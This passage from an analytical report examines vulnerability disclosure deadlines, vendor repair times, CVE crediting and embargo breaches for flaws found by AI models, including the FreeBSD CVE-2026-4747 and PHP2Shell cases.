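| Anthropic, new rule, high or critical | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, new rule, other severities | 40 | 45 | 45 |

Full 90 does publish quickly fixed bugs later than 90+30 did. If the vendor releases a fix t days after the report, and t is no more than 90, the old rule gave publication on day t + 30. The new rule gives day X. Publication is therefore later under the new rule whenever

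t + 30 < X, which is the same as t < X − 30

Disclosure is slower than under the old rule for every bug fixed before day 60 when X is 90, and for every bug fixed before day 30 when X is 60. Only Full 30 is never slower than the old rule.

The effect on the average wait depends on how quickly vendors fix bugs. If they fix every bug within 90 days, the average wait under 90+30 is the average repair time plus 30 days. Full 90 then lengthens the average wait if repairs take less than 60 days on average, and Full 60 lengthens it if they take less than 30. A vendor can prevent the extra delay by asking Project Zero to publish earlier, but it has little reason to draw attention to a bug it has already fixed.

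This delay fits poorly with one of Project Zero's reasons for the change. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so the old 30-day wait gave a false sense of secrecy. But under Full 90, the details of a bug fixed on day 10 stay private for 80 days after the patch. If Silvanovich is right, capable attackers would have the details for most of those 80 days, while people who rely on published reports would still be waiting for them.

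Anthropic's new rule doesn't have this drawback, because it shortens both waits. The longest wait for a serious flaw patched within the deadline falls from 135 days to 60, or from 149 to 74 if the maintainer gets an extension. The rule also gives vendors an incentive to patch before the deadline, which Full X removes. A serious flaw patched on day 29 stays private until day 59, while one with no patch becomes public on day 30.

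All these deadlines still start when the flaw is reported. If a finding waits 200 days for review before it is reported, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 reduces the total delay from 290 days to 230. A shorter deadline could also lengthen the wait before reporting, because a maintainer who has 30 days for each flaw may ask Anthropic to send fewer reports at a time.

### Reasons for shortening the wait, and objections

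Project Zero and Anthropic both say the old deadlines suited a time when a flaw was likely to stay private until its finder published it. They now expect other people with AI tools to find the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic adds that models can help write fixes, so maintainers no longer need as much time.

Project Zero also wants a set publication date so that it doesn't have to agree with vendors on whether a bug is fixed. Under the old rule, this often took several messages for a single bug, especially when the code was not public. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Some vendors now protect users by temporarily switching off the affected code, which makes "fixed" even harder to define. Project Zero will still track fixes but will no longer base the publication date on them.

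The vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports objected to an immediate cut to the deadline. They worried mainly that it would give attackers the details of unfixed bugs while companies were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a very short deadline would push Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones from other finders, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

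Project Zero responded by reducing the period in stages. Silvanovich accepts that waiting still protects users in the short term, although less than it used to. Vendors get nearly 14 months between the announcement and the 30-day rule, which answers the first and third objections if companies use the time well. The schedule addresses the second objection less well, because the bugs Project Zero reports will still have a firm deadline that many other bugs lack.

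CERT/CC raised a more basic objection to periods below 45 days. It considers 45 days already "pretty tough" for a large organisation. In its view, a shorter limit would not help, and announcing flaws that nobody is exploiting may harm the public. Early publication mainly helps attackers if they are unlikely to find the flaw during the embargo, but if they will probably find it anyway, waiting mainly keeps defenders uninformed. Neither Project Zero nor Anthropic gives a rediscovery rate in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell from those documents whether 30 days is better than 45.

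### Projects that have dropped the embargo

Some open-source maintainers have gone further and set no private period for certain bugs. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on a public security mailing list that he was tempted to assume anyone could find a bug that a language model had found, and to stop using embargoes for such bugs. Coopersmith replied in May, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree, and listed the Linux kernel and the makers of three programs that run the internet's naming system.

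Under the Linux kernel project's security guide, anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public". The finder sends the fix and a description through the open patch process, but sends the demonstration and exploit details privately to maintainers. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the kernel's security team had seen several researchers report the same AI-found bugs, often on the same day. The team concluded that an embargo on such a bug would protect nobody.

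This removes most of the public's wait for a sign that the bug exists, but not the wait for proof of how dangerous it was. The public patch shows what the maintainers changed. To confirm the danger, an outsider must write a new demonstration or wait for the private one to be released.

In October curl's maintainers announced that reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities should go to the project's public issue tracker. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, supports this mainly because embargoes are so much work. Developers who must keep a fix secret cannot use their public code repository, automated tests or volunteer reviewers. They also have to keep track of who knows about each bug. Bressers thinks this was manageable when researchers reported a few hundred vulnerabilities a year, but not now that there are hundreds a day. He admits that his predictions about the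 results are speculation, and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers.

Organisations now differ sharply in how a flaw's severity affects when they disclose it. Anthropic will publish serious flaws first, to press for quick repairs. Project Zero ignores severity because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. curl makes minor flaws public first and keeps serious ones private. Early public evidence from curl will therefore overrepresent minor bugs, and readers who judge an AI system by it will tend to underestimate the system.

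The next table sets out the rules as they stood in early December 2026, along with the changes already announced.

| Organisation | Clock starts | Normal limit | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Technical details, with or without a patch |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Report to the vendor | 90 days | Full details 45 days after a patch, or details at the deadline |
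| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | Report to the vendor | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | Full details 30 days after a patch, or details at the deadline |
| OpenAI | No clock | None | Usually what the vendor agrees to |
| CERT/CC | Report to CERT/CC | 45 days | A vulnerability note, with or without a patch |
| Zero Day Initiative | Report to the vendor | 120 days | A limited advisory if there is no fix |
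| linux-distros | First message to the list | 14 days, preferably under 7 | Enough to fix the flaw; exploits can follow later |
| Linux kernel, bugs found with AI | No clock | No embargo | The fix and a description, without exploit details |
| curl, low and medium severity | No clock | No embargo | The report |

### The economics of a deadline

Vendors have an incentive to repair flaws more slowly than the public would like, because users bear most of the harm from an attack. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008) worked out what this implies for deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public body first sets the protected period T, after which it will publish. The vendor then chooses τ, the time at which it releases a patch. In a simplified form, the vendor minimises

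C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

where C is the cost of developing the patch, L is the loss to users from attacks and λ is the share of that loss that falls on the vendor, for instance through lost sales. Hurrying is expensive, so C falls as τ increases. L rises with τ, and rises faster after publication. The public body wants to minimise C + L, with the whole loss included. Since λ is normally less than 1, the vendor chooses a later date than the public body would.

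In an example with invented numbers, each day without a patch costs users $10,000 while the flaw is private and $100,000 once it is public, and the vendor bears 20% of this. Finishing a day sooner costs the vendor $5,000. Before publication, hurrying would save the vendor only $2,000 a day, so it doesn't hurry, even though its users would gain $10,000. After publication, each day of delay would cost the vendor $20,000. The vendor therefore aims to finish just before the deadline, and an earlier deadline produces an earlier patch.

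If the public body set T to zero, users would face the higher losses until the vendor finished the patch. The best period depends on how quickly the vendor can work and how much secrecy protects users. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch, which is a reason to doubt the benefit that Info-Tech expected from the fixed date in 2020.

AI-assisted attackers raise the loss during the private period. If a private day costs users $80,000 instead of $10,000, publication adds only $20,000 a day, so shortening the deadline does less harm. But the vendor's share of the private loss is now $16,000 a day, so it would hurry even without a deadline. The model therefore supports shorter periods when rediscovery is common, but it also implies that the threat of publication would matter less.

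ZDI's history offers some evidence that deadlines speed up repairs. When it first set a six-month limit in 2010, vendors had left about 120 of its reported flaws unfixed, some for as long as three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. ZDI later cut the limit from 180 days to 120, and it credits this change with helping to reduce repair times. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* cites a study of nine years of ZDI data in which vendors adapted quickly to deadlines.

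This evidence comes largely from commercial vendors, which can move staff to urgent repairs. Many AI findings now go to volunteers who have no sales to lose and cannot hire help. For them, hurrying means working evenings and weekends, and if they miss a deadline, the bug may become public before it is fixed. That would still give the public evidence sooner, but it would put the software's users at risk.

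### Overdue reports

A deadline limits the lag only if the finder enforces it. By 9 June 2026, Garrity had counted ten findings on Anthropic's ledger that were more than 90 days old and still unrevealed. Another 168 were due to pass that mark within 30 days. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors a longer deadline of 120 days.

Five months later, in an announcement on 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities it had reported were still not public after its 90-day deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on its dashboard. Zorz observes that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long.

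Anthropic did not say how many there are. The dashboard totals suggest that hundreds of reports of all severities had gone more than 90 days without a patch. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and all of them were at least 164 days old on 2 November. Maintainers had patched 629 findings by then, including any reported after May, so at least 967 of those reports had no patch. If a third of the 1,129 direct reports in the May total were duplicates or withdrawn, as the October correction suggests, about 590 remain. Maintainers may have rejected some of these, and only some would be serious enough for the November notice.

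Waiting past the deadline can be reasonable when a maintainer is close to a fix and publication would expose users, but it adds a large delay for anyone trying to date an AI system's abilities. The ten overdue findings in Garrity's count date from 11 March or earlier. The 30-day extension granted with the announcement ends on 16 December. If any of the ten was serious and still unpublished in November, it would be at least 280 days old by then. A reader who assumed it was 90 days old would date it more than six months too late.

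### Laws that require reports to governments

Some laws require companies to tell a government about a vulnerability quickly without requiring anyone to tell the public. China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, give a vendor two days to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They also generally require researchers to wait until the vendor has a fix before publishing. To publish earlier, a researcher must first assess the need with the vendor and report to the authorities, who make their own assessment.

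The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. A researcher in China therefore cannot run a policy like Project Zero's, which sets a fixed disclosure date regardless of the vendor's progress. If a Chinese AI system finds a flaw and the vendor never repairs it, the government could know within days and the public might never find out. The lack of published findings from Chinese systems is therefore weak evidence that they cannot produce any.

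The vulnerability reporting rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act take effect in September 2026, 21 months after the act entered into force in December 2024, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the act does not require it to give them enough detail to reproduce the attack.

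Bar (2026), in *The EU Is About to Make Linux's Vulnerability Management Problem Harder*, expects the reporting rules to require companies to keep evidence of how they manage vulnerabilities, as well as patch them. Companies will need records of when they learned of an attack, a date that public notices often omit. Most of those records will stay with the companies and the authorities. The reporting duty applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a flaw that an AI system finds first and nobody exploits never triggers it. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about the flaws they have fixed, but the act sets no fixed deadline for publishing the details after a flaw is reported.

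## Patch schedules, quiet fixes and missing credits

Most flaws become public when the vendor releases a fix, before the disclosure deadline. That date depends on how long the repair takes and on the vendor's release schedule. Vendors release some fixes without notice, and many notices don't credit the AI system that found the flaw.

### From report to release

A maintainer who receives a report usually starts by reproducing the problem. VulnCheck lists other questions that maintainers are best able to answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether the flaw falls outside the project's security boundary. Then someone has to write a patch, test it and adapt it to the older versions that people still use.

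Large vendors repeat this work for every version they support. Under its *Security Fixing Policies*, Oracle first fixes the code for its next major release and then works through the supported versions. It tries not to announce a fix until it has one for every affected version and platform, so the public hears about the flaw only when the last fix is ready.

A finished patch may then wait for the next scheduled release, because vendors group patches to help customers plan their maintenance. If releases come every T days and a patch is equally likely to be ready on any day in between, it waits T/2 days on average. That is about 46 days with quarterly releases and 15 with monthly ones. Oracle long released patches quarterly, except in emergencies, but in spring 2026 it added monthly releases for critical fixes, saying that AI had sped up the discovery of flaws.

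Google Project Zero's list of its 2026 reports shows the effect, because it gives a report date and a fix date for most repaired flaws. The team reported five flaws in VirtualBox, Oracle's program for running virtual machines, on 10 August. Oracle fixed all five on 15 September, the day of its monthly release. The next quarterly release was due on 20 October, so under the old calendar the fixes would probably have come 71 days after the report instead of 36. Samsung fixed five flaws in its phones' audio and image software on 6 October, although Project Zero had reported them at different times between 21 July and 3 August.

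If Anthropic reported the flaw, a patch that waits 20 days for a release also delays publication of the full details by 20 days, provided the patch still meets the deadline. Under Project Zero's new rule, the wait doesn't affect when the details are published.

Oracle also obtains CVE numbers in batches and assigns them to particular flaws only three or four weeks before a release. Mosk's measure counts the days from a number's reservation to its publication. For Oracle's products, that count may depend on when the company obtained the batch, so it isn't a safe lower bound.

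Many products contain code from other projects, so a fix made in the original ("upstream") project still has to reach each product. This delay is called the upstream patch gap. An open-source fix is public as soon as it enters the project's code, but the finder may withhold the details while products that contain the code are still vulnerable. The advisory can also come weeks after the fix. *Various memory access violations in 7-Zip* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays a timeline in which GitHub's security researchers reported flaws in 7-Zip, a file-compression program, on 21 April. The developers released a fix six days later, and GitHub published its advisory on 22 May, 25 days after the fix.

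A similar gap can occur within one company. Samsung fixed one flaw on 7 October 2025, but the first phone that Google Project Zero knew had the fix received it 21 days later. The team lists the date of the first protected device as unknown for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws in the 2026 list, so outsiders cannot measure this gap for most products.

### Measured repair times

Google Project Zero's table lists 37 fixes for flaws it reported between June and December 2025, with a median repair time of 75 days. For flaws reported in 2026 and fixed by 3 November, the median is 42 days. The 2026 figure leaves out many of the slower repairs because 50 of that year's reports still have no fix, so the drop may overstate how much faster vendors have become.

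The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for this by counting each open report for as long as it has been open. Let nᵢ be the number of reports that have reached an age of i days without a fix, and dᵢ the number that vendors fix at that age. The estimated share still unfixed after t days is

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all ages i up to t

and the median is the first age at which S falls to one half or below. In the 2026 list, 23 reports reached day 71 unfixed and vendors fixed one of them that day, which takes S from 51.6% to 49.4%. The corrected median is therefore 71 days, and nearly all of the apparent improvement on 2025 disappears. With so few reports left at that age, the estimate could easily move by a week or more as Apple and others fix what is still open.

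The next table gives the figures by vendor. The medians cover only fixed flaws, so they are probably too low for vendors with many open reports.

| Vendor or project | Fixed, 2025 reports | Median days | Fixed, 2026 reports | Median days | 2026 reports still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 | 93.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Samsung Mobile | 9 | 54 | 8 | 75.5 | 4 |
| Adobe | 7 | 49 | 9 | 42 | 0 |
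| Apple | 0 | – | 11 | 60 | 33 |
| Oracle | 0 | – | 5 | 36 | 0 |
| Linux kernel | 0 | – | 5 | 26 | 0 |
| FreeType | 0 | – | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The open-source projects were the fastest. FreeType, which draws the letters on many devices' screens, fixed one flaw on the day it received the report. Microsoft's improvement is striking but is based on only two flaws. Google's own products had some of the longest waits. Five of the six reports overdue on 3 November concerned Android or Pixel phones, and two of those dated from 17 March, 231 days earlier.

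Project Zero's tables do not show which flaws an AI system found. In May 2026, Anthropic gave an average for bugs that an AI system certainly found, saying that those of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it is biased in the same way as the 42-day median, but much more severely.

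### Patches written by AI

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), which tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 real crashes, notes that models often need only seconds to write a patch. Google has added its patch-writing agent CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free bug-finding service for open-source projects, so that maintainers receive a proposed fix with the bug report. The company expects this to shorten the time to a working fix.

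Maintainers have accepted some fixes quickly. During the first week of Trail of Bits' project with OpenAI's models, they accepted 37 of the 64 proposed code changes, according to Pixee's *The Week Big Tech Raced to Fix the Bugs*. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, accepted all eight fixes for their project within hours of the report (Hyrax, 2026). But Trail of Bits' engineers had checked this work before maintainers saw it, and neither source compares these bugs with similar ones reported without a patch.

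A patch can take weeks to release even when the bug report includes a proposed fix. In April 2026 Trail of Bits sent six of Anthropic's findings, each with a proposed patch and tests, to the maintainers of Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript*, the ledger entry for one of them, lists a patch release date of 21 May, 46 days after the report.

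Maintainers also have reason to examine such patches closely. noze's *Model-generated patches* summarises a study by 1Password's research group, which had models write 6,080 patches for six recent vulnerabilities. Only 26.0% fixed the flaw without changing how the software behaved. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the behaviour, and 53.9% failed or introduced a new vulnerability. More than a third of the successful patches blocked the demonstration attack without repairing the underlying cause, so a maintainer who only reran the demonstration would have accepted them. Six vulnerabilities are a small sample for estimating a general failure rate, but the study suggests why a patch written in seconds can take days to approve. There is still no good measurement of how much AI-written patches shorten the whole repair, and the Project Zero medians show little sign of a large effect so far.

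### Fixes that leave no notice

In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They described three, in Ghostscript, the smart-card program OpenSC and the image library CGIF, as "now patched by maintainers". Two weeks later Malcolm (2026) posted *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* to the oss-security mailing list, noting that none of the three seemed to have a CVE number. Only CGIF's fix was in a released version. The other two fixes were only in the projects' code, and the Ghostscript change referred to a bug report that outsiders could not open.

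Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how serious the flaws were. Schwartz (2026), replying on the same list, thought OpenSC's maintainers had made a change they considered pointless in order to stop the reports. Their description of the change called the function they removed "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". Schwartz was interpreting a single remark, and Anthropic had validated the flaw before reporting it. But an outsider who saw only the code change could not tell whether it fixed a dangerous flaw or just stopped the reports. A count of CVE records would have missed all three flaws.

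Both projects later fixed other flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) covers a low-severity flaw with a CVE number and dates its patch to 29 March. Anthropic published the entry on 17 August, 141 days later. It published the Ghostscript entry the same day, 88 days after the Ghostscript patch. Trail of Bits and Claude had both rated the Ghostscript flaw high severity, but its entry has no CVE number, so an outsider searching by CVE number would probably have missed it during those 88 days.

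It is hard to say how often maintainers patch bugs without a public advisory. In May, Anthropic reported that 65 of the 75 serious bugs that maintainers had patched had public advisories, which leaves ten without. Its November totals, 733 CVE and GitHub identifiers and 629 patched findings, are less useful because one finding can have several identifiers and a maintainer may obtain one before there is a patch. At least four of Anthropic's findings have two CVE numbers each.

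Flaws in online services can leave less public evidence. A company that repairs its own servers has nothing for customers to install, so it may see no need for an advisory or a CVE number. Oracle's own staff, for instance, patch its cloud services. If an AI system found a flaw in such a service, outsiders would see neither a new version nor a changed line of code, and would learn of the result only if the company or the finder disclosed it.

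In August 2026 Syed looked up 43 recent CVE records in the US National Vulnerability Database and found them all, but only 14 were marked as analysed. A reader who waits for that analysis before counting a flaw will count it later than its publication date.

### What the credit line leaves out

Syed's census found that many CVE records omit credits even when the issuer knows whom to credit. GitHub asks reporters to accept a credit and displays it on the advisory page. Syed checked 238 CVE records from GitHub whose advisories publicly credited someone, and none included the credit. A user had pointed out the omission in January 2023. GitHub replied that including credits would have made the work two to three times as large, and the request was still open in August 2026. The National Vulnerability Database has no field for credits, so it drops those that other issuers supply. Automated counts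 of AI discoveries from these databases will miss credits that a person could read on the advisory page.

The wording varies too, because each issuer decides how to fill in the field. In April 2026 VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that contained the word "Anthropic", of which 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or related software and 40 credited people at Anthropic or working with it. Most of those 40 credited researchers by name "using Claude from Anthropic", or the security firm Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude". Two named only people, including the record for CVE-2026-5194, the certificate-forging flaw that Anthropic later used to illustrate what Mythos Preview could do. None of the 40 credits included the name of the Claude model used.

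Counting all serious vulnerabilities avoids the problem of missing credits. Epoch AI found that the monthly number of high- and critical-severity CVEs had risen to more than 3.5 times the record from before the Mythos Preview announcement. This total includes unlabelled AI findings, but it also includes flaws found without AI and cannot link any flaw to a particular model.

### CVE-2026-4747

The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic used to introduce Mythos Preview has an unusually complete public timeline. The flaw, a 17-year-old error in the code that checks requests to the operating system's file server, let an attacker take over the machine from the network. Anthropic's ledger entry for the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, dates the report and FreeBSD's acknowledgement to 19 March 2026. markj wrote the fix on 24 March (*rpcsec_gss*, 2026). FreeBSD reserved the CVE number the same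 day, according to OpenCVE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026).

On 26 March FreeBSD added the fix to seven versions of the system within 23 minutes. FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory about three hours later, a week after the report. Anthropic's entry dates the patch to 25 March, which matches because it was still that evening in California. Mosk's measure would give two days for this flaw, because it starts when FreeBSD reserved the number.

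The date of the finding is less certain. The sealed document in Anthropic's ledger dates the discovery to 20 March, which can't be right because Anthropic had reported the flaw the day before. Anthropic also dates the commitment hash to 20 March, but the sealed document contains a creation time of 14 May, so nobody can have computed the hash of that version before then. The model's history gives a better estimate. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026). If its researchers couldn't have used the model on FreeBSD any earlier, it found the flaw between 7 and 30 days before the advisory.

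The advisory and the patch gave outsiders enough information to exploit the flaw. By 29 March, Calif.io had used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, to write two working exploits in about four hours. Anthropic did not release its full report until 2 June, 68 days after the advisory.

Credit for the finding came in stages. FreeBSD's record of the code change names only Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. The advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", and the CVE record uses the same words as a single entry for the finder (GCVE, 2026). A reader on 26 March could tell that a Claude model was involved but not which one, and the best publicly known candidate was Opus 4.6. On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had found and exploited the flaw with no human involvement after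 the first request. Anthropic took 12 days to name the model, longer than FreeBSD took to repair the flaw.

flyingpenguin, a security blog, questioned this account because the advisory was ambiguous and Carlini had used Opus 4.6 for the February findings. On 21 April it added a correction: Carlini had confirmed by email that the model was Mythos Preview. That settles the question for anyone who trusts Carlini and Anthropic, but no independent record confirms it. The ledger entry for the flaw still does not name a model, although the OpenSC and Ghostscript entries do.

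The blog continued to dispute how much the case proved. Eight small open models recognised the flaw in tests by AISLE, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 was able to exploit it, though Carlini and colleagues note that it needed human guidance. Both results also came after the advisory, when the testers already knew the code was faulty, so they are weak evidence that an older model would have found the flaw unaided. But they suggest that a model already available to the public was partly capable of the exploit, which Carlini regards as the more important achievement.

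FreeBSD's next fixes carried the same ambiguous credit line. In *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, the FreeBSD developer cracauer@ could not tell whether it referred to the public Claude or to Mythos Preview. Another participant quoted Colin Percival, who leads FreeBSD's release engineering, asking people who report flaws to say whether they used AI and preferably which model. Percival wanted developers to know what current models could do and to consider running the successful ones on their own code.

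## Leaks, rediscovery and other ways an embargo ends early

An embargo normally ends when the vendor releases a fix or the deadline arrives. It can end sooner if someone leaks the secret, publishes the same flaw after finding it independently, or works out the flaw from a patch. Any of these shortens the public's wait, but perhaps only slightly. In October 2026, a leak, a video released by mistake and an early patch all came in the last two days of an embargo on two critical PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. PHP released the fixes one day ahead of schedule, 81 days after an AI-assisted audit first found the problem.

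### How researchers found the PHP2Shell flaws

PHP limits the memory that each web request can use. If a request reached the limit at a specific moment, PHP could leave internal data half prepared and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2026-109618, to run code on a server without logging in. A second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request could misuse. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a successful attack that used the first flaw against the Apache web server with default settings.

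Calif, the security firm that had earlier built exploits for the FreeBSD flaw, traces the memory problem to 2004 in *php2shell*. That year the researcher Stefan Esser found a flaw in PHP's memory limit and considered the exploit too dangerous to release. In 2020 someone reported a seemingly harmless bug involving the same limit. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed the first signs of CVE-2026-109618 while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit.

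People suspected in 2024 that an attack was possible, but nobody found a way to carry one out. PHP's security team then couldn't agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking existing software, exposing servers to new kinds of crash or forcing many third-party extensions to change. Work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's insistence on consensus and its lack of staff.

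Earlier in 2026, Calif had searched PHP for leftovers of an older class of bug and found none that an attacker could exploit by default. On 30 July it began a new audit under Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects. Calif did not expect to find anything critical, since others had already searched PHP extensively with AI, including in a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that the Foundation had helped arrange. But Calif asked questions based on Esser's old findings, and on 1 August it found a form of the memory bug that it could use in an attack on WordPress, the publishing software. It then found two better variants.

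OpenAI credits the finding to Calif "using GPT‑5.6 Sol", an OpenAI model. The case is therefore good evidence of what that model could do when directed by an expert who knew where to look, but weaker evidence that a model would have found the flaw unaided, because many earlier AI audits had apparently missed it.

Calif reported the flaw to PHP on 11 August, ten days after it was first discovered. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz, a cloud security company that had also used AI models, followed on 24 August, and OpenAI sent further ways to attack the flaw on 18 September. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes OpenAI and Wiz as verifying Calif's discovery. However, the Foundation, which received the reports, calls OpenAI's discovery independent, and OpenAI says the same of Wiz's. The Foundation's and OpenAI's account is probably more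 accurate, although Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI, so the two may have used some of the same methods.

### The leak and the early release

From 11 August, the repair was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. It still took ten weeks, partly because PHP publishes source code, while most people install packages that others build from it. According to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), the fix had to pass through Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat and several layers of ready-made server images. PHP's team also helped adapt the fix to versions it no longer supported, and gave firewall companies time to prepare temporary protection. Nearly 100 vendors were working to the same embargo, which was due to end on 22 October.

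At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began circulating on forums and social media. Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) notes that the posts gave the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. No technical details had leaked at that point. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo by accident, unaware of any restrictions.

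The Foundation brought the release forward to 21 October. It did not release the fix immediately because distributors were still preparing packages, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) puts the leak one day before the scheduled disclosure, which is correct for the new date but not the original.

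Five hours after the leak, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation believes this sped up other people's work on exploits, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Several supposed exploits circulated that evening, but the Foundation did not identify any that worked. Volker Dusch, who handled much of the coordination for PHP, later checked several screenshots on social media and found that the attacks they showed worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

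Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software images, published fixed versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, about six hours before PHP's own release. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives the time of PHP's release as 13:40 UTC, citing a statement by ENISA.

### The dispute over Chainguard's fix

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision in a post. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) presents it alongside the Foundation's reply. Lorenc said one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. He said Chainguard found the same issue itself that night, using its own tools and a frontier AI model given a basic request to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, then received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes.

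Lorenc gives three reasons for releasing early: Chainguard had needed little effort to find and exploit the bug, much was already public about the coming fix, and several security companies had confirmed seeing exploits in use by the evening of 20 October. He argues that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of attacks. Chainguard released the fixed versions to everyone, unlike the security firms that sell early warning to customers. Lorenc also says he notified the disclosure group immediately.

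Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation who wrote its statement on the release, disputes most of this. He replied that the reports in the group's chat channel described only "people probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had reported a successful attack even by the time of PHP's release. He also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc may have told some members of the group and not others, but neither post specifies who was told or when.

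The Foundation also objects that Chainguard's files exposed the fix. An attacker could compare them with the old version to look for the flaw while most PHP users were still waiting for a patch. Its security team knew of no functional exploit when PHP released the fix, which supports Adermann on the central factual question. Barnes adds that if probing were enough to justify an early release, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing. This is slightly overstated, because attempts aimed at a particular unpublished flaw, unlike routine scanning, suggest that the secret is already out. Still, the early release gave Chainguard's customers and other early users only six hours of protection and put everyone else at greater risk during that time.

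### Attacks before the patches

Somebody seems to have known about the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other companies also saw attempts before the release.

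The date does not show where the attackers got their information. Many people knew about the flaws by 17 October, so one of them may have leaked the details. An attacker could also have found the flaws independently, or someone in the disclosure group may have been testing an exploit. The attempts are not evidence that attackers used AI, as Syed and Khan concluded from Amazon's report.

Far more attempts followed the patches. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October, when most sites had had some time to update, but many may never do so. Greig reports that Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might not receive a patch. Waiting until every user had installed the fix would therefore have kept the details private indefinitely.

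### The lag in days

The length of the PHP2Shell lag depends on whose discovery it is measured from. The table shows the number of days from each event to PHP's release on 21 October.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days before the release |
|---|---|---|
| Calif begins its audit | 30 July | 83 |
| Calif first finds a usable flaw | 1 August | 81 |
| Calif and OpenAI report the problem | 11 August | 71 |
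| Wiz reports it | 24 August | 58 |
| Chainguard finds it | 16 October | 5 |
| Someone first attempts to exploit it | 17 October | 4 |
| The CVE numbers leak | 20 October | 1 |

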